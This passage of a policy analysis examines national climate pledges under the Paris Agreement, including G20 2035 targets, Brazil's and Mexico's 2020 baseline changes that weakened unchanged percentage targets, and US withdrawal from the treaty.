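| Weakened | 2 | Brazil, Mexico |
| No update | 2 | India, Turkey |

Brazil and Mexico count as weakened because they raised the baselines behind unchanged percentages.

Such counts depend heavily on their date. A year earlier, Gabbatiss had listed Japan and South Korea among the countries that resubmitted old targets, although both had promised to submit stronger ones later. Japan then raised its target from 26% to 46% below the 2013 level. Australia later raised its target from 26–28% to 43% below the 2005 level. The improvement in targets then slowed. SDG News' *Global Climate Targets Lag* reports that, according to Climate Action Tracker, 69 countries submitted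 updates between 2022 and July 2024, but only five of the 42 the tracker analysed had strengthened their targets.

Some of the 11 stronger G20 pledges also required little new action. China promised an earlier emissions peak, more forest, a larger share of non-fossil energy and lower emissions per unit of GDP. Den Elzen and colleagues found that it would achieve all of these under existing policies. Only its new promise to install 1,200 gigawatts of wind and solar power went further, as they expected existing policies to deliver 800.

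### The 2035 pledges

The third round of pledges lowered projected emissions again, but the gap widened. The most useful figures come from PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, because it applied the same method to the 2030 and 2035 pledges. *The new NDCs for 2035* (Hooijschuur, den Elzen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that countries' unconditional pledges would bring global emissions to 51–51.5 Gt in 2035, about 2.5 Gt below the level expected from the 2030 pledges.

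Over the same five years, emissions fall much faster on paths compatible with the Paris goals than under the pledges. The gap grows by 6 Gt, to 28–29 Gt, for a 1.5°C path, and by 5 Gt, to 14–15 Gt, for a path likely to keep warming below 2°C. The pledged cuts beyond current policy rise from around 2.5 Gt to 3–4 Gt, which Hooijschuur and colleagues do not consider a significant increase.

However, the IEA estimates that the new pledges would let energy-related carbon dioxide emissions grow by 0.4% a year from 2024 to 2035, or fall by 0.3% a year if countries also met their conditional targets. The second round had implied a fall of about 1% a year. Part of the difference is probably due to the exit of the United States, because the IEA no longer counts its abandoned pledges.

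| Measure | 2015–16 round | 2020–22 round | 2024–26 round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | No earlier pledges | 5.5 Gt below the first pledges, both for 2030 (WRI) | About 2.5 Gt below the 2030 pledges, by 2035 (Hooijschuur and colleagues) |
| Pace, energy-related carbon dioxide (IEA) | +0.6% a year | About −1% a year | +0.4% a year, or −0.3% with conditional targets |
| Gap to a 1.5°C path | About 19 Gt in 2030 (Roelfsema and colleagues) | 22–23 Gt in 2030 (Hooijschuur and colleagues) | 28–29 Gt in 2035 (Hooijschuur and colleagues) |
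| Margin over current policy | Roughly 7–9 Gt in 2030 (Roelfsema and colleagues) | About 2.5 Gt in 2030 (Hooijschuur and colleagues) | 3–4 Gt in 2035 (Hooijschuur and colleagues) |

Roelfsema and colleagues used older scenarios and policies, so their gap and margin cannot be compared with the later ones. The drop in the margin after the first round, for example, may be largely due to policies governments adopted in the meantime.

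The new pledges differ widely between groups of countries. The IEA finds that those of advanced economies would cut their energy-related emissions by 5.5% a year. Of the 41 advanced economies with a net zero target, 38 have pledged cuts at least as fast as that target requires. The conditional pledges of emerging markets would keep emissions almost flat. Those of developing economies would allow emissions to grow by 2.6% a year, slightly less than the 2.7% in their previous pledges.

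Climate Action Tracker estimates how much warming pledges would lead to by the end of the century. Its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), published in November, projects 2.6°C if governments meet their 2030 and 2035 targets, the same as a year earlier, and 2.7°C under current policies. The project had already removed the American pledge in 2025, so the American exit does not explain the lack of improvement in 2026. Its estimate fell, from 2.2°C to 2.1°C, only when it also counted binding long-term targets, which lie beyond the current pledges.

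### Why the headline percentages differ

In October 2026, two UN bodies published estimates, six days apart, of how much the new pledges would cut emissions by 2035. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimated 11–15%, according to the summary reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). The UN climate secretariat, assessing largely the same pledges, estimated 6%, or 9% with conditional targets.

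Much of the difference comes from the base year. UNEP measures cuts from 2025, when emissions were 58.4 Gt, so its estimate corresponds to about 50–52 Gt in 2035. Hooijschuur and colleagues estimate almost the same 2035 level, but they report a cut of only 8–9% for unconditional pledges because they measure from 2019, when emissions were lower.

The secretariat's estimates also depend on which countries have submitted pledges. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reports that its synthesis covers countries that produce 71% of global emissions. The 2025 edition had only 64 new NDCs, covering about 30% of emissions, and the secretariat warned against drawing global conclusions from them. It nevertheless modelled the missing pledges and estimated a 10% cut for the world. *UNFCCC report shows global emissions could fall 12% by 2035* (GreentechLead) puts the estimate at about 12% a few weeks later, with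 86 NDCs from 113 parties. By October 2026 the estimated cut had fallen to 6%. This drop does not mean that governments halved their ambition within a year, because real pledges had replaced modelled ones and the United States had left the total.

Some totals also leave out emissions from forests and other land. On that basis, UNFCCC's *2022 NDC Synthesis Report* put 2030 emissions under the second-round pledges at 52.4 Gt, almost the same as the 52.6 Gt of 2019. WRI, however, calculated a 7% cut over the same period.

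The size of the gap depends on which path analysts choose. UNEP's 2026 gap to 1.5°C is 16 Gt, counting conditional pledges, but it would have been 25 Gt on the path UNEP used a year earlier. That path assumed that deep cuts began in 2020. They did not, so UNEP replaced it with one that starts in 2025, lets warming peak at 1.7–1.8°C and returns to 1.5°C by 2100. The switch alone reduced the gap by 9 Gt. The new path requires cuts of 5.7% a year instead of 5.0%, because emissions kept rising while governments waited.

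Warming estimates can also change for reasons other than the pledges. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) lowered the warming projected under full implementation of the pledges to 2.3–2.5°C, but attributed some of the improvement to changes in method. A year later, Hürriyet Daily News reported a UNEP figure of 2.6°C.

Analysts must also decide how to treat a pledge that is weaker than current policy. PBL and Climate Action Tracker assume that the country will follow its policies and emit less than its pledge allows. This is sensible for forecasting emissions, but it credits the pledges with cuts they do not require.

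### How the G20 members compare

Fourteen G20 members other than the United States had submitted 2035 targets by the end of March 2026. Most targets in the table come from WRI (2025). The emissions figures come from the country tables in *Analysis of the impact and ambition of the new NDCs for 2035* (den Elzen, Hooijschuur and colleagues, 2026), the preprint behind PBL's estimates. Those tables are still drafts, so small differences mean little.

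Emissions are in millions of tonnes and refer to unconditional targets. Pace is the average yearly change from 2021 to 2030, then from 2030 to 2035, with a minus sign for a fall. The path column shows the strictest least-cost path that the 2035 pledge fits, according to Hooijschuur and colleagues. Margins are given for 2030, then 2035. A negative margin means the pledge allows more emissions than current policies would produce.

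| Member | 2030 target | 2035 target | Level | Pace | Path | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 43% below 2005 | 62–70% below 2005 | 351 → 209 | −10, −28 | Misses 1.5°C; no 2°C estimate | −19, 114 |
| Brazil | 53.1% below 2005 | 59–67% below 2005 | 1,204 → 952 | −102, −50 | 2°C | 721, 829 |
| Canada | 40–45% below 2005 | 45–50% below 2005 | 487 → 446 | −26, −8 | 2°C | 132, 52 |
| China | Over 65% less carbon per unit of GDP than 2005 | 7–10% below peak | 13,232 → 12,808 | +5, −85 | Neither | −1,003, −1,721 |
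| EU | 55% below 1990 | 66.25–72.5% below 1990 | 2,093 → 1,425 | −126, −134 | 1.5°C | 182, 16 |
| India | Emissions per unit of GDP | Emissions per unit of GDP | 3,981 → 5,001 | +127, +204 | Neither | −16, −715 |
| Indonesia | 31.89% below projection | 1,489 at most | 1,984 → 1,791 | +75, −39 | 2°C | −456, −316 |
| Japan | 46% below 2013 | 60% below 2013 | 766 → 575 | −38, −38 | 2°C | 30, 28 |
| Mexico | 35% below projection | 364–404 | 719 → 387 | +17, −66 | 2°C | −98, 206 |
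| Russia | 30% below 1990 | 33–35% below 1990 | 1,713 → 1,615 | +63, −20 | Neither | −1,075, −854 |
| South Africa | 350–420 | 320–380 | 392 → 360 | −10, −6 | Neither | 10, 41 |
| South Korea | 40% below 2018 | 53–61% below 2018 | 441 → 321 | −21, −24 | 2°C | 24, −22 |
| Turkey | 41% below projection | 643 | 701 → 647 | +19, −11 | Neither | −155, −80 |
| UK | 68% below 1990 | 81% below 1990 | 263 → 156 | −18, −21 | 1.5°C | 100, 179 |

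The Indonesia row combines figures based on two readings of the target. WRI's figure covers both of the country's scenarios, while the preprint gives 1,791 for the unconditional pledge.

All 14 members except India pass the test of level. India's targets do not set a quantity of emissions, so its result depends on how fast researchers expect its economy to grow.

Canada most resembles the invented country described at the start. Its percentage target rose, but the average yearly cut falls from 26 million tonnes before 2030 to 8 million afterwards. Canada's Net-Zero Advisory Body had recommended a cut of 50–55%. The average yearly cut also shrinks after 2030 in Brazil and South Africa, but grows in Australia, the EU, South Korea and the UK.

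Five members, including China and Russia, appear to move from rising to falling emissions, partly because their 2030 targets are loose. Russia emitted 1,148 million tonnes in 2021 and could emit 1,713 million in 2030 without breaking its pledge, so its apparent fall after 2030 starts from a level it may never reach.

The EU's margin drops from 182 million tonnes to 16 million because its policies are now nearly enough to meet its pledge. Its target fits a 1.5°C path, so a small positive margin doesn't prove that a target is weak. Brazil has by far the largest margin, 829 million tonnes in 2035, which could mean that its target is ambitious or that Brazil is unlikely to meet it.

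Least-cost paths place emissions cuts wherever they are cheapest, which may be unfair to poorer countries. Hooijschuur and colleagues therefore also divided the global effort by income, by equal future emissions per person, and by equal total emissions per person, past and future. Five pledges fit a 1.5°C path under at least one of these rules or the least-cost method: those of the EU, the UK, China, India and Turkey. The last three qualify because of their smaller past emissions per person. If every country chose the rule that suited it best, the pledges would still add up to too little.

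### Pledges weaker than current policy

China, India and Russia have pledged 2035 emissions levels above what researchers expect them to emit. Together, their pledges exceed the central projections in the table by about 3.3 Gt. Projections of emissions under current policy are uncertain, but these three pledges and Turkey's are above the highest estimate in the preprint. South Korea's and Indonesia's fall within the range of estimates, so their negative margins may not be real.

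Hooijschuur and colleagues find that, across all countries, pledges of this kind would add 6.0–6.8 Gt to global emissions if governments emitted as much as their pledges allow. Taken literally, the unconditional pledges would permit higher emissions in 2035 than current policies are likely to produce. The headline figure of about 51 Gt is based on the assumption that these governments will emit less than their pledges allow.

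China's pledge is the clearest example. The emissions it permits fall by about 0.4 Gt between 2030 and 2035, so it passes a progression test based on level. But China's projected emissions fall by 1.1 Gt over the same period, so the amount by which permitted emissions exceed projected emissions grows from 1.0 Gt to 1.7 Gt. PBL's method counts the projection instead of the pledge, so its global total includes the 1.1 Gt fall, which equals nearly half of the 2.5 Gt by which the third round appears to improve on the 2030 pledges.

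China's new target does make progress in other ways. WRI points out that it is the country's first absolute target for the whole economy and its first to cover all greenhouse gases. Earlier pledges covered only carbon dioxide, and China's emissions of other greenhouse gases alone would put it among the world's ten largest emitters. An absolute target also makes it easier to compare the next pledge with this one. Nigeria made a similar change when it replaced a target based on projected emissions with a cut of 32.2% from the 2018 level.

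Changes in emissions estimates can also make an existing pledge look stronger or weaker. The NewClimate Institute (2022) moved Brazil from on track to off track because projected emissions from land use had risen. Mexico became comfortably on track after its emissions inventory was revised.

### Targets for 2030

Few governments used the third round to improve their 2030 targets as well. By the end of March 2026, 104 of the 180 parties with an active NDC had submitted 2035 targets, counting the EU and its members as one party. Only around 15 parties, which together produce about 1% of global emissions, had updated their 2030 targets. WRI found in November 2025 that none of the wealthier, high-emitting countries had done so. Montenegro was one of the few to strengthen its 2030 target, from a 35% cut to a 55% cut relative to 1990.

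These revisions are the only part of the third round that allows a comparison of two targets for the same year. They also affect warming, which depends on cumulative emissions. UNEP estimates that every five years of emissions at current levels adds about 200 Gt of carbon dioxide and raises peak warming by around 0.1°C. A country that keeps a weak 2030 target and promises steeper cuts afterwards can therefore cause more warming than if it had strengthened that target, even if its emissions in 2035 are the same.

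The treaty allows countries to revise their pledges between rounds but does not require it, so the governments that left theirs unchanged broke no rule. The first global stocktake had concluded in 2023 that existing pledges were too weak, and WRI notes that UN decisions had urged countries to strengthen their 2030 targets. Their inaction suggests that the date of the next compulsory pledge influences governments more than a general call for ambition.

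### What the pledges reveal about the clause

The second round is the best evidence for defenders of repeated pledging. Most governments replaced a 2030 target with a stronger one, and the total fell by 5.5 Gt. But a sizeable minority weakened theirs, so the clause did not reliably set a minimum. The third round is weaker evidence because some of the reduction came from setting targets for a later year.

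The progress since then falls short of the accelerating spiral that some negotiators predicted. But this shortfall does not establish that the clause made states hold back, since easy targets can have other causes. UNEP notes that solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts since 2015, so a target that was demanding when a government wrote it could have become easy later. That explanation is less convincing for the 2035 pledges of China and Russia, because researchers already expected emissions below the pledged levels around the time those governments submitted them.

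Growth in global emissions slowed from 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8% a year since 2016, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). The slowdown does not establish cause either, because cheaper technology, national politics and the treaty as a whole could all have contributed.

The text of a pledge gives only limited evidence of why a government chose its target. The German environment agency Umweltbundesamt (2026) examined 75 NDCs to distinguish those that explicitly refer to the global stocktake from those that only cover the same themes. A reference can show that officials had read the stocktake's findings, but they might have chosen the same target without the stocktake. A government's internal papers would be better evidence if they showed which targets ministers considered and whether anyone argued for a lower one because the next pledge would have to go further.

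## Brazil and Mexico in 2020: weaker pledges with unchanged percentages

In December 2020, Brazil and Mexico sent the UN new climate pledges that repeated the percentage cuts in their old ones. Both pledges nevertheless allowed higher emissions than before, because each government now counted its cuts from a higher baseline. The limit that a percentage target sets follows from a short formula:

permitted emissions = baseline × (1 − percentage cut)

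If the percentage stays the same, raising the baseline by a third raises the limit by a third.

### Brazil's two baselines

In 2015 Brazil promised to cut its net emissions, which subtract the carbon that forests absorb, to 37% below the 2005 level by 2025. It also gave an "indicative" figure of 43% by 2030. An annex listed 2005 emissions as 2.1 Gt and the resulting limits as 1.3 Gt for 2025 and 1.2 Gt for 2030. This pledge became Brazil's first NDC when the country ratified the Paris Agreement in September 2016.

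*Brazil's Nationally Determined Contribution (NDC)*, which the government submitted in December 2020, kept the 37% cut and made the 43% cut a full commitment. It left out the tonnages and referred instead to the inventory in Brazil's Third National Communication, a periodic report to the UN, for the 2005 figure. That inventory put 2005 emissions at about 2.8 Gt.

In *NDC and the carbon trick maneuver* (2020), which the Swiss charity Fastenaktion republished, the Brazilian civil-society coalition Observatório do Clima calculated that Brazil would have needed a 57% cut to keep its 2030 emissions limit. The same calculation for 2025 gives 53%.

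| Target year | Cut in both pledges | Limit from a 2.1 Gt baseline | Limit from a 2.8 Gt baseline | Cut that would have kept the old limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 37% | 1.32 Gt | 1.76 Gt | 53% |
| 2030 | 43% | 1.20 Gt | 1.60 Gt | 57% |

The extra 0.4 Gt in 2030 is nearly as much as Brazil emitted from all its energy use in 2019. Observatório do Clima estimated the country's total net emissions that year at 1.57 Gt. The old pledge therefore required a cut of almost a quarter by 2030, while the new one allowed a slight increase. A later official figure puts 2019 emissions at 1.71 Gt. From that level, the new pledge required a cut of only about 7%, compared with 30% under the old one.

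Most of Brazil's scope to change its emissions was in how much forest it cleared. Loggers and farmers cleared 10,129 square kilometres of the Amazon in 2019, against a national policy goal of 3,925. Observatório do Clima concluded that Brazil could meet the new 2030 limit even if clearing continued at about the 2019 rate. The government had also dropped the 2015 annex's aims of ending illegal deforestation in the Amazon by 2030 and restoring 12 million hectares of forest.

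### The case for updating the data

Brazil had good scientific reasons to revise its inventory. Most of the change came from land use, as La Rovere, Prolo and Borges (2021) explain in *Scientific and legal analysis of the new Brazilian nationally determined contribution (NDC)*. Satellites measure fairly well how much forest is lost each year. To convert that area into emissions, scientists must also estimate how much plant matter stood there beforehand, often from old aerial surveys or from forest inventories that cover a small part of the country. Better estimates can change the emissions total by hundreds of millions of tonnes.

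Observatório do Clima agreed that such revisions are normal and that targets should use the latest inventory. The government had also said in its pledge that it might recalculate the 2005 figure as methods improved. Keeping the percentage unchanged can even be fairer, depending on which years the revision affects. In the invented example below, a country promises a 40% cut and then revises its data.

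| | Original data | Every year revised up by 20% | Only the base year revised up by 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-year emissions | 100 | 120 | 120 |
| Current emissions | 80 | 96 | 80 |
| Limit after a 40% cut | 60 | 72 | 72 |
| Cut still needed from the current level | 25% | 25% | 10% |

If the old method missed the same share of emissions in every year, keeping the percentage requires the same effort, and keeping the old limit of 60 would make the target much harder. If the error was mainly in the base year, keeping the percentage cuts the remaining effort by more than half.

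Brazil was much closer to the second situation. The Third National Communication raised the 2005 figure by 0.7 Gt, but according to Rainforest Foundation Norway's *Brazil increases emission allowance in new climate plan*, it put 2010 emissions at only 1.3 Gt. La Rovere and colleagues write that emissions in 2012 were already close to the original 2030 limit of 1.2 Gt. These figures do not suggest that Brazil had been underestimating its recent emissions by a third. Climate Action Tracker's *CAT Climate Target Update Tracker* likewise objected that Brazil's estimates of past emissions had changed without any change in the situation for the future.

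Brazil had already reported the revised figure in the Third National Communication, submitted in April 2016. Five months later, it ratified the treaty with the 1.2 Gt limit still in its pledge. The next inventory lowered the 2005 figure again in January 2021, only weeks after the new pledge.

The government also argued that its pledge was a progression, writing under the heading for Article 4.3 that a 43% cut by 2030 was an increase on a 37% cut by 2025. But both figures had been in the 2015 pledge, and the only change was that 43% was no longer "indicative". In a covering letter, the government called the document a "new first" NDC. Prolo and Borges, who wrote the legal half of the analysis with La Rovere, think this label was meant to avoid the progression clause, which applies only to "successive" pledges. They point out that every other country with a 2025 target submitted a second NDC.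 The two defences are hard to reconcile, since a government that thinks the clause does not apply does not need to show that it complied.

Cutting emissions had not become impossible either. In 2018, La Rovere's team had worked with experts from different sectors to model Brazil's emissions. In the model, additional measures that those experts considered feasible reduced net emissions to 1.0 Gt in 2030, comfortably below the original limit, even with strong economic growth. The model predates the surge in deforestation of 2019 and 2020, so its projection was already out of date when Brazil submitted the new pledge. But the surge was partly a result of policy. Between 2004 and 2012, Brazil had cut its annual emissions by more than 1 Gt through inspections, action against illegal clearing and credit rules that required farmers to obey environmental law.

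### Mexico's higher projection

Mexico measured its cuts against a business-as-usual projection of its 2030 emissions. On 30 December 2020, it repeated its promise to bring emissions 22% below that projection, or 36% below with outside support. Climate Action Tracker's *CAT Climate Target Update Tracker* entry for Mexico reports that the new projection was almost 2% higher than the one in the first pledge.

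If the old projection is 100, a 22% cut allows emissions of 78. If the projection rises to 102, the same cut allows 79.6, and Mexico would have had to promise a cut of about 23.5% to stay at 78. The change is far smaller than Brazil's, but a forecast is easier to adjust than an inventory because it depends on assumptions about future growth and policy. Mexico's new projection was slightly lower for transport, power, and oil and gas, but higher for farming, industry and waste. Land-use emissions also rose in the new projection, while they stayed constant in the old one.

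Climate Action Tracker, which leaves land use out of its ratings, estimated that Mexico's unconditional limit outside land use rose from 763 to 774 million tonnes and its conditional limit from 625 to 638 million. These estimates assume that land would absorb the same tonnage as in the first pledge. If Mexico instead expected land use to contribute the same percentage, the unconditional limit outside land use would not change, although the total including land would still rise with the projection. Nobody outside the government could tell which assumption was right, because Mexico had stopped publishing how much each sector would contribute to the target.

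Mexico kept both percentages and expanded its plans for adapting to climate change, but it dropped an earlier commitment to halve emissions from their 2000 level by 2050.

Even without the higher projection, Mexico had only repeated its target, which may have breached its own law. AIDA's *Mexico’s climate commitments lack ambition* (2021), by a lawyer at an environmental law organisation for the Americas, notes that the General Law on Climate Change treats the NDC as an instrument of national policy. The law also has a principle of progressivity, which requires targets to advance gradually. Mexican claimants therefore had an argument that did not depend on the word "will" in the Paris Agreement.

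### First reactions

Brazil's change was easy to miss. Rainforest Foundation Norway recalls that many observers at first thought the country had reconfirmed its 2015 pledge. WRI's *STATEMENT* (2020) criticised the 2030 target as "no stronger" than before and did not mention the baseline. On 11 December, the day after Observatório do Clima published its calculation, the head of the UN climate secretariat, Patricia Espinosa, thanked Brazil for its submission in a letter that the foreign ministry published as *Letter from the Executive Secretary of the United Nations Framework Convention* (2020).

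Climate Action Tracker then rated Brazil's targets "Highly insufficient" and moved Mexico's unconditional target down a category to the same rating. It concluded that both countries had broken the requirement of progression. A difference of only 11 million tonnes lowered Mexico's rating, so its old target must have been close to the boundary. Climate Action Tracker's *Mexico* page shows that in September 2021 the project rated the country's target "Critically insufficient" when compared with its fair share of the global effort. The project introduced a new rating method that month, so this second drop does not mean that Mexico had weakened its target again.

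Official criticism was more general. AIDA reports that UNEP and the European Commission stressed that Mexico needed to be more ambitious, particularly on energy. According to Climate Action Network's *Brazil's NDC Magic* (2021), UNEP also named Brazil as the only G20 country whose update lowered its ambition, although den Elzen and colleagues later counted Mexico as well.

### Brazil's return to its original limit

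At the Glasgow climate conference in November 2021, Brazil announced that it would raise its 2030 cut from 43% to 50%, and it submitted the new target in 2022. The government now measured the cut against a lower baseline, taken from the January 2021 inventory. Climate Action Network calculated that the new target only restored the 2015 limit, and The Brazilian Report, a news site, complained that the government kept changing the baseline.

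Published estimates of the new baseline differ. La Rovere and colleagues give 2.4 Gt, while the percentages and limits in Brazil's 2023 pledge imply 2.56 Gt. A 50% cut from 2.56 Gt allows 1.28 Gt, still slightly above the original limit.

President Lula's government completed the correction in late 2023 by replacing the percentages with absolute emissions limits of 1.32 Gt for 2025 and 1.2 Gt for 2030, according to Climate Action Tracker.

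| Submission | 2005 baseline | Cut by 2030 | 2030 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2.1 Gt | 43% | 1.20 Gt |
| December 2020 | 2.8 Gt | 43% | 1.60 Gt |
| 2021–22 | 2.56 Gt | 50% | 1.28 Gt |
| Late 2023 | 2.56 Gt | 53.1% | 1.20 Gt |

Brazil's percentage thus rose by ten points in eight years without lowering the 2030 limit. The last two submissions both pass the progression test, even though they only returned Brazil to its original limit, because the weakened 2020 pledge had become the standard of comparison.

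The 2035 pledge, submitted in November 2024, does go further, with a range of 0.85–1.05 Gt, or 59–67% below the 2005 level. Política por Inteiro's *Brazil's NDC paves the way for transition away from fossil fuel* (2024) calculates that this is 39–50% below 2019 emissions. The 2030 limit stayed at 1.2 Gt, so the weaker end of the range requires a further cut of only 0.15 Gt in five years. Carbon Brief's *COP29* (2024) reports that the government will judge the ambition of later pledges against this weaker end, 1.05 Gt. A future government could therefore choose a limit of 1.0 Gt and call it a progression, even though Brazil has already named 0.85 Gt as a possible result for 2035. Climate Action Tracker's *2035 NDC* analysis finds that the gap between Brazil's targets and a 1.5°C path has grown.

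Mexico corrected its target faster than Brazil, raising its unconditional cut from 22% to 35% in November 2022. On the scale used above, that lowers the limit from 79.6 to about 66, if the projection stayed where it was in 2020. Mexico would have had to raise the projection by another 18% to bring the limit back to the level of its first pledge. Its 2035 pledge sets a range of 364–404 million tonnes, so it no longer depends on a projection.

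### Exposure, courts and elections

The order of events suggests that Brazil corrected its pledge largely because the weakening had been exposed. President Bolsonaro's government, which had weakened the pledge, also announced the 50% target, almost a year before the election that removed it from office. The correction was partly automatic, since the new inventory alone would have lowered the 2030 limit from 1.60 to 1.46 Gt at an unchanged 43%. The further fall to 1.28 Gt required a decision, which Brazil announced in Glasgow, where its pledge would attract the most attention. That choice fits the publicity explanation, although the government may have had other reasons, such as hopes of selling carbon credits under the rules that the conference was about to settle.

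The election had more effect on the 2025 target and on how the targets were expressed. A 37% cut from 2.56 Gt would have allowed 1.61 Gt in 2025, well above the original 1.3 Gt. In late 2023, Lula's government restored the 1.3 Gt limit and stated both limits in tonnes, so another revision of the 2005 figure would no longer change them. That left little time to act on the 2025 target.

Campaigners also went to court in both countries. In April 2021, six young Brazilians sued the federal government over the changed baseline. The government eventually restored the original limits in its own submissions, without a court order. In Mexico, Greenpeace challenged the 2020 pledge, and later in 2021 a federal court provisionally suspended it. This put the first pledge back in force while the case continued. The court could do this without deciding how much Mexico ought to cut, because there was an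 older pledge to return to. The practical effect was small, since the two pledges differed by only about 2%.

The lawsuit and foreign pressure may both have contributed to Mexico's stronger target of 2022. An election cannot explain the change, because Andrés Manuel López Obrador was president throughout.

In neither country did the Paris Agreement's own bodies force a correction, since none of them may judge what a pledge contains.

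### Checks that would catch a changed baseline

Restating the old target on the new baseline would have exposed both changes on the day of submission. The equivalent percentage is:

1 − (old baseline ÷ new baseline) × (1 − old percentage cut)

For Brazil's 2030 target, this gives 1 − (2.1 ÷ 2.8) × 0.57, or about 57%. A government that then submits 43% has visibly lowered its target by 14 points. The formula also works when a baseline falls. Brazil's fell from 2.8 to 2.56 Gt, which lowered the equivalent of its December 2020 target from 43% to about 38%. Brazil could therefore fairly claim that 50% was stronger than its previous pledge, though not stronger than its first.

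This check assumes that the old limit in tonnes is the right standard. If a revision raises emissions in every year, meeting the restated percentage will take more effort than the government originally promised, so analysts would also need recent emissions under both methods, as in the invented example above. A government with a good reason for keeping its percentage could use the same figures to prove that it has one.

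Absolute emissions limits make successive pledges easier to compare. Brazil's first pledge included them, but only in an annex "for clarification purposes", which made them easier to drop. Limits in the target itself are safer, but an old limit still becomes easier to meet if a later inventory lowers the emissions estimates for every year.

A limit on net emissions also doesn't specify how much carbon forests must absorb. Brazil's 2026 climate plan projects that land use will absorb 75 million tonnes more than it emits in 2030. The rest of the economy could then emit 1,275 million tonnes within the 1.2 Gt limit. Under the first pledge, Climate Action Tracker had put that figure at 890 million. It therefore lowered its rating of the target from "Almost sufficient" to "Insufficient", although the limit had not changed. A separate limit on emissions outside land use would prevent countries from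 using forest absorption to allow higher emissions elsewhere.

Governments should also have to explain each change of method. Paris reporting rules already call for each party to say when it might update its reference figures. Brazil answered in one sentence that it might do so as inventories improved, but did not explain how the update had changed its limits. La Rovere and colleagues argue that the treaty's accounting rules make each country responsible for showing that its data are consistent and comparable. A useful explanation would give base-year and recent emissions under both methods, and the old and new limits in tonnes. For a target like Mexico's, it would also list the assumptions behind the projection and the expected contribution of land use. The UN's technical reviewers are not allowed to judge whether a pledge is adequate, but they could check this arithmetic.

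## Withdrawal and changes of government

Brazil and Mexico weakened their pledges while staying in the Paris Agreement. A new government that dislikes its predecessor's pledge can also leave the treaty, or keep the pledge on file but drop the policies meant to meet it. The progression clause does not directly prevent either.

### Leaving the treaty

Under Article 28 of the Paris Agreement, a party can give notice of withdrawal only after the treaty has bound it for three years. The withdrawal takes effect a year after the UN receives the notice. A party that leaves the 1992 climate convention also leaves the Paris Agreement automatically.

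The Paris Agreement took effect for the United States on 4 November 2016, four days before Donald Trump won the presidency. Trump announced in June 2017 that the country would leave, but he could not give notice until November 2019. A United Nations spokesperson confirmed that the letter was dated 4 November, the first possible day. The withdrawal took effect a year later, on 4 November 2020, the day after the election that Trump lost. President Biden accepted the treaty again on his first day in office, and 21st Century Chronicle, a news site, dates the American return to 19 February 2021, 107 days after the withdrawal.

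The second withdrawal was faster because the three-year wait had already ended under Biden. The United Nations' formal record, *United States of America* (2025), shows that notice was given on 27 January 2025 and took effect on 27 January 2026. WRI's *The United States Withdraws from the UNFCCC* (2026) reports that on 7 January 2026 Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 international organisations and treaties, including the climate convention. According to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026), withdrawal from the convention takes effect on 27 February 2027, so the United States was still a party in early December 2026.

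| Withdrawal | Notice | Effect | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, Kyoto Protocol | 15 December 2011 | 15 December 2012 | None |
| United States, Paris Agreement (first) | 4 November 2019 | 4 November 2020 | 19 February 2021 |
| United States, Paris Agreement (second) | 27 January 2025 | 27 January 2026 | None by December 2026 |
| United States, climate convention | 27 February 2026 | 27 February 2027 | |

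Leaving the convention will make it harder to return to the Paris Agreement, because only parties to the convention can join the agreement. A future president who wanted to return would have to rejoin the convention first, and American lawyers disagree about whether the Senate's 1992 consent would still cover that.

Canada's exit from the Kyoto Protocol followed a similar timetable but had a different motive. Canada had promised to keep its emissions 6% below the 1990 level on average from 2008 to 2012, but they were far above that target. Its withdrawal took effect 16 days before the period ended. If it had stayed, Kyoto's rules would have added its excess emissions, plus a 30% penalty, to its obligations in the next period. The environment minister, Peter Kent, said that compliance would cost about C$14 billion. The Paris Agreement has no such penalty, and missing a target does not in itself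 breach it, so the United States had much less to avoid by leaving.

### What the American exit changed

UNEP estimated in 2025 that the US exit from the Paris Agreement would cancel about 0.1°C of the previous year's 0.3°C improvement in projected warming. Climate Action Tracker found that removing the American pledge and net zero target raised its warming projection by 0.06–0.07°C. According to Hürriyet Daily News, the exit was one reason the UN's projected cut in global emissions by 2035 fell from 10% in its 2025 synthesis to 6% in 2026.

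These figures measure the loss of pledged emission cuts, which may be larger or smaller than the loss of actual cuts. The IEA treats the US withdrawal as abandoning the pledges of April 2021 and December 2024. If the United States would have missed those targets anyway, leaving the treaty added less to future warming than the estimates suggest. Repealing domestic policies can raise emissions whether or not the country stays in the treaty.

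Some legal duties also survive withdrawal. In its 2025 opinion (paragraph 315), the International Court of Justice held that duties under customary international law are the same for all states, whichever climate treaties they have joined. A state that withdraws must therefore still prevent significant harm to the climate and cooperate with other states. A state outside a treaty may in some cases satisfy these duties by cooperating much as the treaty's parties do. If it does not cooperate in this way, it bears the "full burden" of demonstrating that its policies comply.

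A state that withdraws from the Paris Agreement no longer has to submit a pledge every five years or make each pledge go further than the last. It could lower its target without breaching Article 4.3, but it would still have to show that it was exercising due diligence under customary law. That duty is hard to enforce, because the International Court of Justice needs a state's consent to hear a case against it. The Congressional Research Service's *World Court Details Countries' Climate Obligations* (2025) adds that a customary duty may not bind a state that has persistently objected to it.

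### Lowering a pledge

In spring 2017, some of Trump's advisers wanted to stay in the Paris Agreement with a weaker target. The United States had pledged to cut emissions to 26–28% below the 2005 level by 2025. Whether it could lower that target depended largely on Article 4.11, under which a party "may at any time adjust" its pledge "with a view to enhancing its level of ambition".

The case for allowing a downward adjustment came mainly from Americans who had worked on the treaty. According to C2ES's *Legal Issues Related to the Paris Agreement* (2017), to which Biniaz and Bodansky contributed, Article 4.11 encourages stronger pledges but does not forbid weaker ones. On this reading, Article 4.2's requirement that parties "maintain" successive NDCs means only that a party must always have one in place. C2ES also reports that negotiators considered and rejected a ban on downward revisions.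 Some feared that a ban would lead governments to make weaker first pledges (the ratchet effect). Others thought the treaty would last longer if governments could adjust their pledges instead of leaving.

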